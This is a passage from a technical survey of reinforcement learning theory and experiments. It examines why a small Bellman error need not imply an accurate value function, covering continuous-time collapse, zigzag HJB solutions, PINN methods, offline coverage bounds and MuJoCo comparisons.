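| 0.1 | 0.990 | 100.5 | 0.0120 |
| 0.01 | 0.9990 | 1,000.5 | 0.00121 |
| 0.001 | 0.99990 | 10,000.5 | 0.000121 |

A critic whose values can be off by up to 0.005 in either direction always ranks the two actions correctly at d = 0.1 but may reverse them at d = 0.01.

Leemon Baird described this collapse in 1994 and proposed learning the advantage, a rescaled difference A = (Q − V)/d that does not vanish. In the corridor, it is 0 for walking toward the exit and approaches −0.121 for walking away. Baird tested the method only on a linear-quadratic problem. Tallec and colleagues proved the collapse for smooth systems in general and adapted the method to deep networks.

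Splitting Q into V + dA creates a new ambiguity. Subtracting any function g(s) from V and adding g(s)/d to A leaves Q unchanged, so a network could have the right Q with the wrong V. Tallec and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring A to be zero for the action the policy takes. They build this condition into the network by subtracting its advantage output for that action from its advantage output for every action.

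They compared their method with DDPG, a standard algorithm that learns Q directly, on five simulated control tasks with different time steps. Their method performed reasonably at every step length on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. With shorter steps, DDPG got worse on the four-legged robot and on a running robot called Half-Cheetah, and became more erratic on the pendulum. The results for balancing a pole on a cart were too noisy to interpret, and their method's performance on Half-Cheetah may also have depended on step length. The experiments measured rewards, not value errors, so they show that short steps harm learning but not how far the learned values were from the true ones.

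*q-Learning in Continuous Time* (Jia and Zhou, 2022) defines a function q as the rate at which Q changes with the length of the time step. For a deterministic system, q is the bracketed expression in the formula above, and the HJB equation is the condition that the largest q over all actions is zero. An agent can therefore learn q without first choosing a time step. Their earlier *Policy Gradient and Actor-Critic Learning in Continuous Time and Space* (2021) derives the corresponding formula for systems with random shocks.

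Q remains meaningful in continuous time if actions can't change abruptly. Kim et al. (2019), in *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations for Q-Learning in Continuous Time*, limit how fast the control can change, so the current action keeps affecting the system for some time. They show that Q is then the unique viscosity solution of its own HJB equation.

### Zigzags

The collapse of Q makes a correct solution hard to use. A separate problem is that wrong functions with kinks can satisfy the Bellman equation almost everywhere, as in the corridor example.

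Suppose the walker in the 20-metre corridor wants to leave as soon as possible, and V is the number of seconds this takes. The true value is the distance to the nearer exit, which is zero at both ends and 10 in the middle. The HJB equation is |V′| = 1.

Any zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 that is zero at both ends satisfies this equation except at its corners. One such zigzag has ten teeth, each two metres wide and one second high. According to this function, the walker can leave within a second from anywhere, but a walker who follows its greedy policy goes to the nearest valley and stays there.

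A program that checks the equation at random positions has essentially no chance of landing on one of the 19 corners. A smooth network has to round the corners, but if each rounded section is a millimetre wide, the mean squared error of the equation is still below 0.001.

The viscosity condition rules out every zigzag except the true value function. Because V is now a cost, the two comparisons swap, so peaks are allowed and valleys fail for the same reason the false peak did earlier. A zigzag with no valleys between the exits can only rise once and then fall once, so it must be the true value function.

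The Bellman equation in discrete time detects the valleys without any extra condition. When each step lasts d seconds, it reads

V(x) = d + min{ V(x − d), V(x + d) },

apart from a shorter last step at an exit. At a valley of the ten-tooth zigzag the left-hand side is 0, but the right-hand side is 2d. The equation fails at every position less than d from one of the nine valleys between the exits. With one-second steps these positions make up 90 percent of the corridor. At a hundredth of a second they make up 0.9 percent, and in the limit only the valleys themselves remain. The peaks pass at every step length.

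Grid methods benefit from the same effect. Munos proved convergence for a broad class of grid-based reinforcement learning algorithms. For equations with a suitable uniqueness principle, a theorem by Guy Barles and Panagiotis Souganidis gives three conditions under which a numerical method converges to the viscosity solution. One is monotonicity, which means that raising the estimate at one grid point never lowers the result at another. The corridor equation above has this property, but an ordinary neural network trained on |V′| = 1 does not.

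Grids become impractical as the number of state variables grows. *Learning HJB Viscosity Solutions with PINNs for Optimal Control* (Shilova, 2024) gives the example of a pole on a cart, which has four state variables. With 32 points for each, the grid has about a million states.

### Networks trained on the HJB equation

A neural network can represent the value function without a grid. A programmer can compute the network's slope with respect to the state exactly, insert it into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation at sampled states, and train the network to reduce the squared error in the equation. Researchers now call networks trained this way on differential equations physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs.

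Munos, Baird and Moore (1999), in *Gradient Descent Approaches to Neural-Net-Based Solutions of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation*, tried this approach on the "Car-on-the-hill", a control problem with two state variables. The learned value function and the resulting control were both poor. They attributed this to the many functions that satisfy the equation almost everywhere, and showed the same failure on a simple one-dimensional problem. Their explanation is consistent with the zigzags, but the car result alone is not enough to tell whether training converged to a wrong solution or failed in some other way.

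In *Least Squares Solutions of the HJB Equation With Neural Network Value-Function Approximators*, Tassa and Erez (2007) continued to minimize the same error. They had no guarantee of convergence, but found experimentally that starting with a short time horizon and gradually lengthening it helped.

Shilova, Delliaux and colleagues, in *Learning HJB Viscosity Solutions with PINNs for Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, change the equation itself. They add a small multiple ε of the second derivative and reduce ε during training. In the corridor the equation becomes

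1 − |V′| + εV″ = 0.

At the bottom of a smooth valley, the slope is zero and V″ is not negative, so the left-hand side is at least 1 and the equation fails. A peak can satisfy it because V″ is negative there. The solution is the true value function with a rounded top. Its maximum is about 9 for ε = 1 and 9.9 for ε = 0.1.

The result depends heavily on how fast ε shrinks. In one comparison from Shilova's talk, halving ε every 10, 25 or 75 passes through the training data produced value estimates of about 56, 42 and 1 for the same task. Shilova therefore used a schedule that starts with fixed reductions and later adapts them to the training error. The table gives the average total rewards reported in the talk, including those for PPO and A2C, two widely used algorithms that do not use the HJB equation.

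| Task | HJB network | PPO | A2C | Grid method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3,810 | 3,274 | 2,180 | 4,134 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,697 | Not reported |
| Swinging the pole up first | 723 | 971 | 91 | Not reported |
| Acrobot, a two-link pendulum | 506 | 1,387 | Not reported | Not reported |

According to the paper's abstract, the networks outperform popular algorithms when time is nearly continuous. But in the talk's figures, the network beats PPO on one task, ties on another and loses on two. These figures are good evidence that the method can produce useful controllers, but weaker evidence that it finds the viscosity solution, since total reward does not measure error in the value function.

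*PINN-based viscosity solution of HJB equation* (2023) also reports that a network trained directly on the HJB error converges to a wrong solution unless it happens to start near the right one. *Bridging Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds the HJB error to PPO's usual loss and justifies this with a theorem that PINNs converge for a class of linear equations. The theorem does not cover the HJB equation, because the maximum over actions makes it nonlinear, and the zigzags arise from this nonlinearity.

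Fixing the policy removes the maximum and makes the equation linear. If the walker's direction is given at every position, the equation determines the sign of the slope, and no zigzag can satisfy it. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Policy Iteration* (2024) alternates between solving this linear equation and improving the policy, and proves that policy iteration converges to the viscosity solution. *Neural Policy Iteration for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) uses the linear equation to bound a network's average squared error, which would be hard when training on the full HJB equation. It also shows that the error in the value function's slope limits the error in the policy.

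*Neural Hamiltonian Operator* (2025) conjectures but does not prove that, when the HJB equation contains a maximum, learned functions with vanishing HJB error converge to the viscosity solution under extra conditions. One condition is equicontinuity, which roughly means that the functions cannot become arbitrarily steep or jagged. The corridor example shows that this condition is not sufficient by itself. Rounding the ten-tooth zigzag ever more sharply brings the mean squared HJB error to zero without any slope above 1, yet the functions converge to the zigzag instead of the viscosity solution. The conjecture therefore depends on its monotonicity condition, which ordinary training does not enforce.

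*Viscosity-Informed Generative Actor-Critic for High-Dimensional Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) trains on the two viscosity inequalities instead of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) error. It covers problems with random shocks on a bounded region, where under its assumptions the value function is the only continuous viscosity solution. *Continuous-Time Value Iteration for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends HJB-trained networks to several agents. It notes that the evidence that physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) can handle many state variables comes from equations with smooth solutions.

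These methods address kinks, but the tangent lines in the growth model have none. Adding εV″ to the HJB equation doesn't exclude these lines. They have V″ = 0, so they satisfy the new equation for every ε, whereas the true value function k + √k satisfies it only when ε is zero. A network that had learned one of the lines would therefore have zero error at every stage of the schedule.

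## What a small or partial Bellman error implies

In discrete time, with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, a bounded critic that satisfied the Bellman equation at every state would be the true value function. Trained critics satisfy the equation only approximately, or only on their training data.

### Errors that cancel

Let Q^π be the true value function of a policy π, and write the critic's estimate as Q = Q^π + Δ, where Δ is the value error. Substituting this into the Bellman equation, the Bellman error ε at a state-action pair is

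ε(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) + Δ(s, a) − E[ r + γ Q^π(s′, a′) + γ Δ(s′, a′) ].

The true value function satisfies the equation, so its terms cancel and leave

ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ E[ Δ(s′, a′) ].

The Bellman error is the current value error minus the discounted average value error one step later. If the two have the same sign, most of the error cancels. Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate this with two critics, one that is 100 too high everywhere and one that is randomly too high or too low by 1. With γ = 0.99, both have an average Bellman error of 1.

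The table adds a third critic, whose errors alternate in sign around a loop of two states. The table applies when each pair always leads to the same next pair.

| Critic's error, with γ = 0.99 | Size of value error | Average size of Bellman error | Mean squared Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high by 100 everywhere | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Too high or too low by 1 at random | 1 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Alternately too high and too low by 0.503 | 0.503 | 1 | 1 |

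Most programmers minimize the squared Bellman error, which makes the critic that is off by 100 look better than the one that is off by 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this can happen in any problem and by any margin. For every number C, there are two critics such that the first has a value error more than C larger than the second's at every state-action pair, but an average Bellman error more than C smaller.

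### Limits on the value error

The same identity can be read in the other direction, as Δ(s, a) = ε(s, a) + γ E[Δ(s′, a′)]. This has the form of a Bellman equation in which the Bellman error takes the place of the reward. A bounded value error is therefore the expected discounted total of all the Bellman errors that the policy will meet:

Δ(s, a) = E[ ε₀ + γ ε₁ + γ² ε₂ + … ].

Bellman errors of 1 at every step produce a value error of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. If their signs alternate, the value error has size only 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.503. These two cases are the extremes, because the largest value error always lies between M/(1 + γ) and M/(1 − γ), where M is the size of the largest Bellman error.

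Fujimoto and colleagues state the same limits for averages, so an average Bellman error of 1 would allow an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. They report that networks in their experiments came close to both ends. However, they weight each pair by how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted, and their proof of the upper limit works only if those weights stay the same after one more step. The weights do stay the same for a policy that has settled into its long-run pattern of visits, but not on a path that never revisits a pair. If the only Bellman error on such a path is at step 299, it contributes to the value error at all 300 steps from 0 to 299. The average value error is then 300 times the average Bellman error, three times the stated maximum.

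Someone who knows the signs of the Bellman errors and has data from the policy itself can determine the value error at the start by adding up the discounted, signed errors. This is the same calculation as running the policy and comparing its rewards with the critic's prediction.

### One missing transition

In the two-state example of Fujimoto and colleagues, where the second state's transition is missing, the estimate for the first state can be wrong by any amount even when the Bellman error on the data is zero. A correct estimate can also have a large Bellman error. If γ = 0.99 and the critic assigns the first state its true value of 0 but assigns −50.5 to the second, the Bellman error at the first state is about 50.

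The general proof follows from the sum above. Suppose the policy can get from a recorded pair to a pair missing from the data, and suppose a second problem is identical except for an extra reward x at the missing pair. The second problem's true value function satisfies the original Bellman equation at every recorded pair, because the rewards and transitions there are the same. If it is used as an estimate of the original value function, its error at the starting pair is x times the expected discounted number of visits to the missing pair. This number is positive, so a suitable x produces any error, and the data are equally consistent with both problems.

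Restricting the critic's output to the possible range limits the error but does not eliminate it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error at the missing pair can be at most 100. If the policy reaches that pair after 100 recorded steps, discounting reduces the error at the start to at most 37.

A missing pair acts like a missing boundary condition in an HJB problem. If the walker in the 20-metre corridor always walks right, the equation inside the corridor is 0.1V = V′, which every function A e^(0.1x) satisfies. The reward of 1 at the right-hand exit determines A. Without it, the equation fixes the ratios between values at different positions but not the values themselves. Similarly, recorded transitions make the values along a path depend on the value at the pair where the path leaves the data.

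A missing pair differs from an exit in two ways. The value at an exit is normally part of the problem's statement, but the critic is supposed to learn the value of a missing pair. Recording the missing transition doesn't supply that value, because it only adds an equation that refers to another pair, which may also be missing. Unlike a boundary, which lies at the edge of a region, a gap in the data can be anywhere, for instance at an untried action in a state the agent has visited a thousand times.

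A network's value at a missing pair also can't be set freely, since adjusting the network on the data changes its output elsewhere. Fujimoto and colleagues give a condition under which this helps fitted Q-evaluation, which holds the target fixed during each round. An exact round reduces the largest value error on the data if that error is larger than γ times the largest error in the average next value. Suppose the critic is off by 50 at the first of the two states and by 20 at the second. One round reduces the error at the first state to 19.8. Bellman residual minimization can reach zero loss by changing the second estimate instead, without improving the first.

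### Filling the gaps by exploring

An agent that keeps exploring can record the missing transitions itself, but this may take a very long time. *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2025) studies an agent that solves logic puzzles by making one yes-or-no decision after another. A partial solution has value 1 if it can be completed successfully and 0 otherwise. The agent starts with a large set of candidate value functions, uses them to guide its attempts, and discards every candidate that violates the Bellman equation at a state it has visited.

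The construction combines K independent puzzles into one, so that the agent must start by making the first decision of every puzzle. Only one combination of these K decisions can succeed, and the candidate value functions initially favour the right decision no more than the wrong one. A failed attempt eliminates only the candidates that predicted success for the combination just tried. The other wrong candidates are still Bellman-consistent on everything the agent has seen. The expected number of attempts is therefore at least 2^(K−1), or 524,288 for 20 puzzles.

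The same bound holds for goal-conditioned value functions, which predict whether the agent can get from any state to any other. Hindsight Experience Replay trains such functions and also uses the states that failed attempts reached. This doesn't help here, because all the candidate functions already predict correctly which partial solutions lead to which. They differ only in their predictions of whether a partial solution can still succeed.

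The theorem is about how quickly the Bellman equation singles out a correct value function, which it eventually does. It also describes an idealized learner that eliminates hypotheses. Neural networks do not learn this way, but Pinon and colleagues expect similar trouble in practice. The puzzles themselves are not hard, since a standard logic solver that deduces new rules from its failures can handle each one separately.

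### Transitions that are rare in the data

Often the data contain the relevant transitions, but too few of them. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, derive a bound for this case. Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed data set, with no further trials. Let C be the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between how often the policy visits a pair and how often the pair occurs in the data. The bound takes three steps:

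1. The error in the policy's predicted total reward is 1/(1 − γ) times the average Bellman error over the policy's visits.
2. That average is at most the root mean square of the Bellman error over the same visits.
3. This in turn is at most √C times its root mean square on the data.

With γ = 0.99 and a root mean square Bellman error of 0.01 on the data, the prediction can be off by up to 1 if C = 1 and up to 10 if C = 100. If a pair is missing from the data, C is infinite and the bound places no limit on the prediction error, as in the two-state example.

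Jiang and Xie also bound the Bellman error that remains after training on n transitions. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, their bound on the error in the predicted total reward falls to about 1 only when n reaches 100 million times C, multiplied by a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant. This is a worst-case bound, so real problems may need far fewer transitions.

The guarantee assumes Bellman completeness, which means that for every function the critic can represent, it can also represent the right-hand side of the Bellman equation computed from that function. Enlarging a network can break this condition, because the network must then also represent the right-hand side for each function added.

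Under Bellman completeness, a state-action pair missing from the data can be harmless. If the critic is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and action, the data only have to cover the average features of the policy's visits. Without completeness, covering all the features is not enough, even when the critic can represent the value function of every policy exactly. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, presents a lower bound for this case. The number of samples needed grows as (d/2)^H, where d is the number of features and H the number of steps. With 20 features and 10 steps, that is ten billion.

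### Random transitions

All these bounds take the Bellman error on the data as known. In a random environment, measuring it is a problem in itself. The Bellman error compares Q(s, a) with an average over possible next states, but each recorded transition contains only one of them. If the reward is fixed, the expected squared temporal-difference error at a pair is

(Bellman error)² + γ² × (variance of the critic's value at the next state).

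*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that the variance depends on the critic, so it is "not a harmless constant". A critic can lower the loss by assigning the possible next states values that are closer together than their true values.

In a standard example, an episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends, with a reward of 1 from B and 0 from C. Without discounting, the true values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Their squared temporal-difference errors add up to 0.25 per episode, all from the random step out of A. The values 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 give a total of only 0.125, so minimizing this loss leads to the wrong values for B and C even with unlimited data.

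Leemon Baird, who identified the problem in 1995, proposed drawing two independent next states from the same state-action pair and multiplying the two temporal-difference errors. The average of the product equals the squared Bellman error. This method, called double sampling, requires a simulator that can return to a given state. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) points out that logged data cannot replace such a simulator.

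Another remedy is to train a second function to predict the target, then subtract that function's remaining loss, which estimates the variance. The second function must be able to represent the right-hand side for every possible critic, which again amounts to Bellman completeness. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the bias because its target is fixed during each round, so the variance is constant. But it can diverge even with unlimited data and a one-parameter critic that can represent the true value function exactly. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) notes that deterministic environments have no variance to remove.

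### Two processes with the same data

Sutton and Barto's textbook describes a case in which no method can recover the Bellman error from the data. *Conditions on Features for Temporal Difference-Like Methods to Converge* (Hutter, Yang-Zhao and Majeed, 2019) works through this case, which compares two processes that involve no decisions.

The simpler process has two states, A and B. A always leads to B with no reward. B returns to A with a reward of 1 or stays in B with a reward of −1, with equal probability. The other process has three states, A, B₁ and B₂, and the last two look the same to the critic. A leads to B₁ or B₂ with equal probability and no reward. B₁ always returns to A with a reward of 1. B₂ gives a reward of −1 and leads to B₁ or B₂ with equal probability.

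An observer who can't tell B₁ from B₂ sees the same sequences with the same probabilities in both processes. A critic that outputs zero everywhere has zero Bellman error in the two-state process, because the rewards in B average to zero. In the three-state process, its error is −1 at B₁ and 1 at B₂. The process spends a third of its time in each state, so the mean squared Bellman error is 2/3.

The critic with the lowest Bellman error also differs between the two processes. With γ = 0.9, it assigns zero everywhere in the two-state process, but about −0.33 to A and 0.17 to B in the other. An algorithm that uses only the data must give the same answer for both, so its answer is wrong for at least one. This problem arises only when the critic's inputs fail to distinguish states that behave differently, but that is common when an agent relies on a camera or a few sensors.

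*Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) proposes a different target, called the Bellman risk. It averages the error over everything that gives the critic the same input, then squares the result, so the data determine it. The critic that outputs zero has zero Bellman risk in both processes.

They use the example of a corridor to show that this can also lead to better actions. An agent can leave by a door on the left for a reward of 1, or walk right through ten cells that all look alike. Each step into a cell gives a reward of −1, and leaving at the far end gives 10, so walking right earns 0 in total and the door is better. The critic must assign one value to all ten cells. For the policy of always walking right, minimizing the Bellman error gives 10, the value of the last cell. Minimizing the value error gives the average, 5.5. Minimizing the Bellman risk gives 1, the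 true value on entering the corridor. After including the −1 for entering, walking right appears to be worth 9, 4.5 or 0, so the agent chooses the door only if the critic minimizes the Bellman risk. Eberhard and colleagues prove that minimizing this risk always gives the entry value if the agent enters each group of lookalike states in the same way every time.

### When wrong values give right actions

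Here the critic with the lowest value error ranked the wrong action first. A critic with a large value error can still rank all actions correctly. This happens whenever the error depends on the state but not on the action, as when every value is 100 too high. If no action value is off by more than e, the greedy policy is optimal whenever the best action in each state beats the others by more than 2e.

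If the gap is smaller, a small value error can cause a large loss because the agent can repeat the wrong choice at every step. Suppose a single state has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.8 per step, and γ = 0.99. The best policy has a return of 100. Taking the worse action once and the better one from then on gives 99.8. A critic that assigns 99.9 to both actions is off by 0.1 on each, but an agent that follows it may take the worse action every time and get a return of 80. The loss of 20 equals 2e/(1 − γ), the largest loss that a value error of e can cause.

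Applying the upper limit on the value error to two policies gives a bound in terms of the Bellman error. Suppose the error in the Bellman optimality equation lies between −p and q at every state-action pair.

- The greedy policy's own Bellman equation has the same right-hand side as the one for the best policy. The critic therefore overestimates the greedy policy by at most q/(1 − γ).
- The critic underestimates the best policy by at most p/(1 − γ).

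The critic values the greedy action at least as highly as the best one, so the greedy policy loses at most (p + q)/(1 − γ). In the example with two actions, the Bellman errors are −0.001 and 0.199, so the bound is exactly 20. If the critic is 100 too high everywhere, the Bellman error is 1 everywhere, so q = 1, p = −1, and the bound is zero. The bound depends on how much the Bellman error varies. If we know only that the size of the error never exceeds M, we have to allow for a loss of 2M/(1 − γ).

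With averages instead of maxima, the loss is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the difference between the average Bellman error over the greedy policy's visits and the average over the best policy's visits. The data therefore need to cover both policies. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* cites earlier experiments in which the Bellman error was a poor guide to performance unless the data matched the states that the best policy visits. Covering the greedy policy is harder because it favors actions that the critic overestimates, including untried ones.

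### Knowing the value but not the action

Many offline methods therefore use deliberately low value estimates where data are scarce, with the aim of needing data that cover only the best policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that this coverage is not enough in general, even when Bellman completeness holds and the true function is known to be one of four candidates.

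In their example, an agent first chooses between two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.5 + g, where g is small. Each button then leads to a final room through one of a very large number of intermediate states. The better button leads to room B, where a safe action gives a reward of 1. The other button leads to room A, where the safe action gives 0. Room A also has two other actions, one of which gives 1 and the other −2. The data contain only the safe action.

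The best possible reward is 1 in either room. All four candidates therefore agree on the intermediate states and differ by only g on the buttons, so the learner can estimate the best policy's reward almost exactly. But it can't tell which button leads to the room where the safe action is rewarded, and guessing loses about 0.5 on average. To find out, it must either detect the difference in reward, which takes on the order of 1/g² samples, or see the same intermediate state in two separate transitions, one entering it and one leaving it, which takes on the order of √N samples when there are N states. With g = 0.001 and a trillion states, either method takes about a million samples, and decreasing g while adding states raises that number without limit.

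Liu and colleagues also prove that learning becomes possible under further conditions, for example when Bellman completeness holds, the data cover the best policy, and there is a clear gap between the best action and the next best in every state. Their guarantee weakens as the gap shrinks, in proportion to one over the gap squared.

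## Experiments comparing Bellman error with value error

The bounds above allow very different value errors for the same Bellman error. Finding where trained networks fall within that range requires tasks with known true values.

### Five simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues used five standard benchmarks from the physics simulator MuJoCo (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid), in which a simulated robot must learn to run or walk. For each robot, they trained an expert policy with TD3, a common algorithm for continuous actions, and then froze it. All the critics for that robot estimated the value of this fixed policy.

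The data contain a million recorded transitions at each of six noise levels. At level 0, the robot follows the expert exactly. At level 0.3, for example, it takes a random action 30 percent of the time and otherwise takes the expert's action plus a random disturbance. At any level above 0, almost none of the recorded actions are exactly what the expert would have done.

They find the true value of a recorded state and action by resetting the simulator to that point and letting the expert run for 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, the discount falls to about 0.00004 by the end of the run, so later rewards hardly matter. They report the value error as a fraction of the expert's average true value, so a critic that always outputs zero would score about 1 on the expert's own data.

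The simulator and the expert are both deterministic, so one run per point is enough. Determinism also removes the double-sampling problem, because the temporal-difference error on each transition equals the Bellman error.

The experiments compared direct minimization of the squared Bellman error (Bellman residual minimization), fitted Q-evaluation and Monte Carlo regression. Here, fitted Q-evaluation takes its target from a second copy of the network, whose weights move 0.5 percent of the way toward the trained network's after each step. Monte Carlo regression doesn't use the Bellman equation. It trains the network to predict the discounted rewards that followed each recorded action. It needs the expert's own data, because rewards recorded under a noisy policy would reflect that policy's value instead of the expert's.

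### Lower Bellman error, higher value error

On the expert's own data, all three methods worked fairly well. Direct minimization had the lowest Bellman error in the learning curves, followed by fitted Q-evaluation and then Monte Carlo regression, but it typically had the highest value error. The ordering was the same with 50,000 transitions instead of a million, and with ten times as much training.

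The differences in value error were small, however, and the reversal did not occur in Hopper, where fitted Q-evaluation had both lower Bellman error and lower value error than direct minimization in the final figures.

Noisy data separated the methods much more clearly. The table gives the mean squared Bellman error and the normalized value error.

| Task | Noise | Direct: Bellman error | Direct: value error | Fitted: Bellman error | Fitted: value error |
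|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35.38 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343.37 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0 | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
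| Humanoid | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

In all 25 combinations of task and nonzero noise level, direct minimization had the lower Bellman error but the higher value error.

The two columns are in different units, so the gap between them is larger than it looks. On HalfCheetah the expert's average true value is about 1,382, so a value error of 0.50 means the critic is off by about 690, while its root mean square Bellman error is only 0.3. If the Bellman error were about 0.3 everywhere the expert goes, the value error could be at most about 30, even if every error had the same sign. The critic must therefore violate the Bellman equation badly at state-action pairs outside the data.

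*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through the same failure by hand in a version of the engine-replacement problem where the data leave out one of four state-action pairs, the replacement of a high-mileage engine. If the estimate for that pair is too high by 10, the Bellman equation can still hold exactly at the other three pairs while their value errors are between 7.36 and 9.00.

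Fujimoto and colleagues also found that the estimates from direct minimization tended toward zero and were usually closer to the noisy policy's value than to the expert's, which was the correct target. They then trained critics to evaluate a weaker policy instead of the expert. On the noisiest data, this change of policy had almost no effect on the estimates.

### One complete trajectory

Missing data cannot explain every large value error. In a further test, Fujimoto and colleagues trained each critic on a single 1,000-transition run of the expert and treated the last step as the end of the task. To keep the values from shrinking toward the end, they added a final reward about equal to the value of earning the average reward forever. The data then contained every transition that mattered, and only the true values satisfied all the Bellman equations.

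The table gives average absolute errors, with the value error in reward units.

| Task | Direct: Bellman error | Direct: value error | Fitted: Bellman error | Fitted: value error | Monte Carlo: Bellman error | Monte Carlo: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.41 | 23.39 | 0.76 | 8.89 | 2.76 | 2.75 |
| Hopper | 0.07 | 5.54 | 0.12 | 1.13 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Walker2d | 0.16 | 8.87 | 0.16 | 1.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
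| Ant | 0.42 | 16.02 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Humanoid | 0.12 | 4.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

When both errors are plain averages over a complete trajectory, the ratio of value error to Bellman error does stay between about 0.5 and 100. It was as high as 77 for direct minimization of the Bellman error on Hopper and as low as 0.72 for Monte Carlo regression on Humanoid. Plots of the errors along the trajectory show that critics trained with the Bellman equation overestimated or underestimated values over long stretches, so the errors on the two sides of the equation mostly cancelled and the Bellman error stayed small.

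On Ant, the three methods ranked in the same order by Bellman error as by value error. Direct minimization had the highest Bellman error there, although it was the only method trained to minimize that error. Part of its poor result must therefore come from incomplete optimization.

### Where the Bellman error is informative

Critics are hardest to compare by Bellman error when they were trained by different methods, because each method produces its own pattern of errors. Fujimoto and colleagues also compared critics trained by the same method, using ten training runs at each noise level.

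On the expert's own data, the correlation between Bellman error and value error was between 0.74 and 0.99 for direct minimization. For fitted Q-evaluation, it was between 0.72 and 0.81 on four tasks, but only 0.11 on Humanoid. The analysis excluded the 30 percent of fitted critics with the highest Bellman errors, since outliers can distort the correlation. Within one method, then, the Bellman error can be a usable training objective on data from the policy itself. Some of the correlation may reflect the difference between clean and noisy training data.

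With a noise level of just 0.1 in the test data, the correlation between Bellman error and value error for direct minimization was negative on all five tasks, between −0.46 and −0.83, so critics with lower Bellman errors tended to be less accurate.

### Why holding the target fixed helps

Both methods use the same equation, but they give different results when an action is missing from the data. Suppose every step gives a reward of 1, the true value is therefore 100 everywhere, and a critic's estimates all start at zero. The data contain one transition, which leads to a state where the expert's action was never recorded.

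If the critic stores the two estimates separately, minimizing the Bellman error directly by gradient descent raises the first to about 0.505 and lowers the second to −0.5. The Bellman error is then zero, since 0.505 ≈ 1 + 0.99 × (−0.5), so learning stops even though the first estimate is still almost 100 too low.

Fitted Q-evaluation can't lower the second estimate to make the equation hold. Its first round raises the first estimate to 1. In a network, this usually raises the estimates for similar actions too. If the unrecorded action's estimate rises by about as much each round, the first estimate reaches 1.99 in the second round, 2.97 in the third, and continues toward 100. If the unrecorded action's estimate stays at zero, the first estimate stays at 1.

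The method therefore depends on the network generalizing well during training, which it can fail to do. On HalfCheetah, fitted Q-evaluation diverged in several runs at noise levels 0.1 and 0.2. Fujimoto and colleagues excluded those runs from the averages, so the published figures make the method look more reliable than it was. The exclusion does not weaken the evidence against the Bellman error. The loss that fitted Q-evaluation minimizes was no better than the Bellman error as a measure of accuracy, so the method's advantage lies in how it trains the critic.

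In all five tasks, the expert's value function is the only bounded solution of its Bellman equation if the equation holds everywhere. The experiments therefore show what networks do when the data don't determine all the values or training leaves some error. They can't show whether a network would learn the true curve or a tangent line in the growth model, where both satisfy the equation at every level of capital. They also evaluate a fixed policy, so they don't measure how well an agent would perform if it used the critic to choose actions.

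### Longer tasks

Small errors have more chances to add up when a task takes many steps. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tests this with a "combination lock", a chain of states in which one action advances and the other returns to the start. It compares a standard one-step method with a 64-step method, whose targets add up the rewards of 64 steps before using a value estimate. On a chain of 4,096 states, the 64-step method needs 64 updates instead of 4,096 to carry information from the end to the start.

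The one-step critics had high errors against the true values on long chains, and changing the training settings did not fix this. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) reports the same sharp growth in error in a modified version of the task, but its 64-step critics diverged when the data contained any corruption. Targets that span many steps include the recorded actions, so they can mix the value of a bad policy into the estimate of a good policy's value.

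### An earlier test with policies

Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, asked a related question about choosing a policy. They generated 100 random decision problems, each with 30 states and four actions, and computed every quantity exactly, so neither sampling noise nor a badly fitted critic could affect the result.

One method adjusted the policy to maximize its average value. The other minimized the error in the Bellman equation for the best policy, using the current policy's true value function. That value function satisfies its own policy's equation exactly, so the error measures how much the agent could gain by improving one action and then returning to its policy.

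Minimizing this error did improve the policies, but less than maximizing value did. Policies could also get better while their Bellman error rose.

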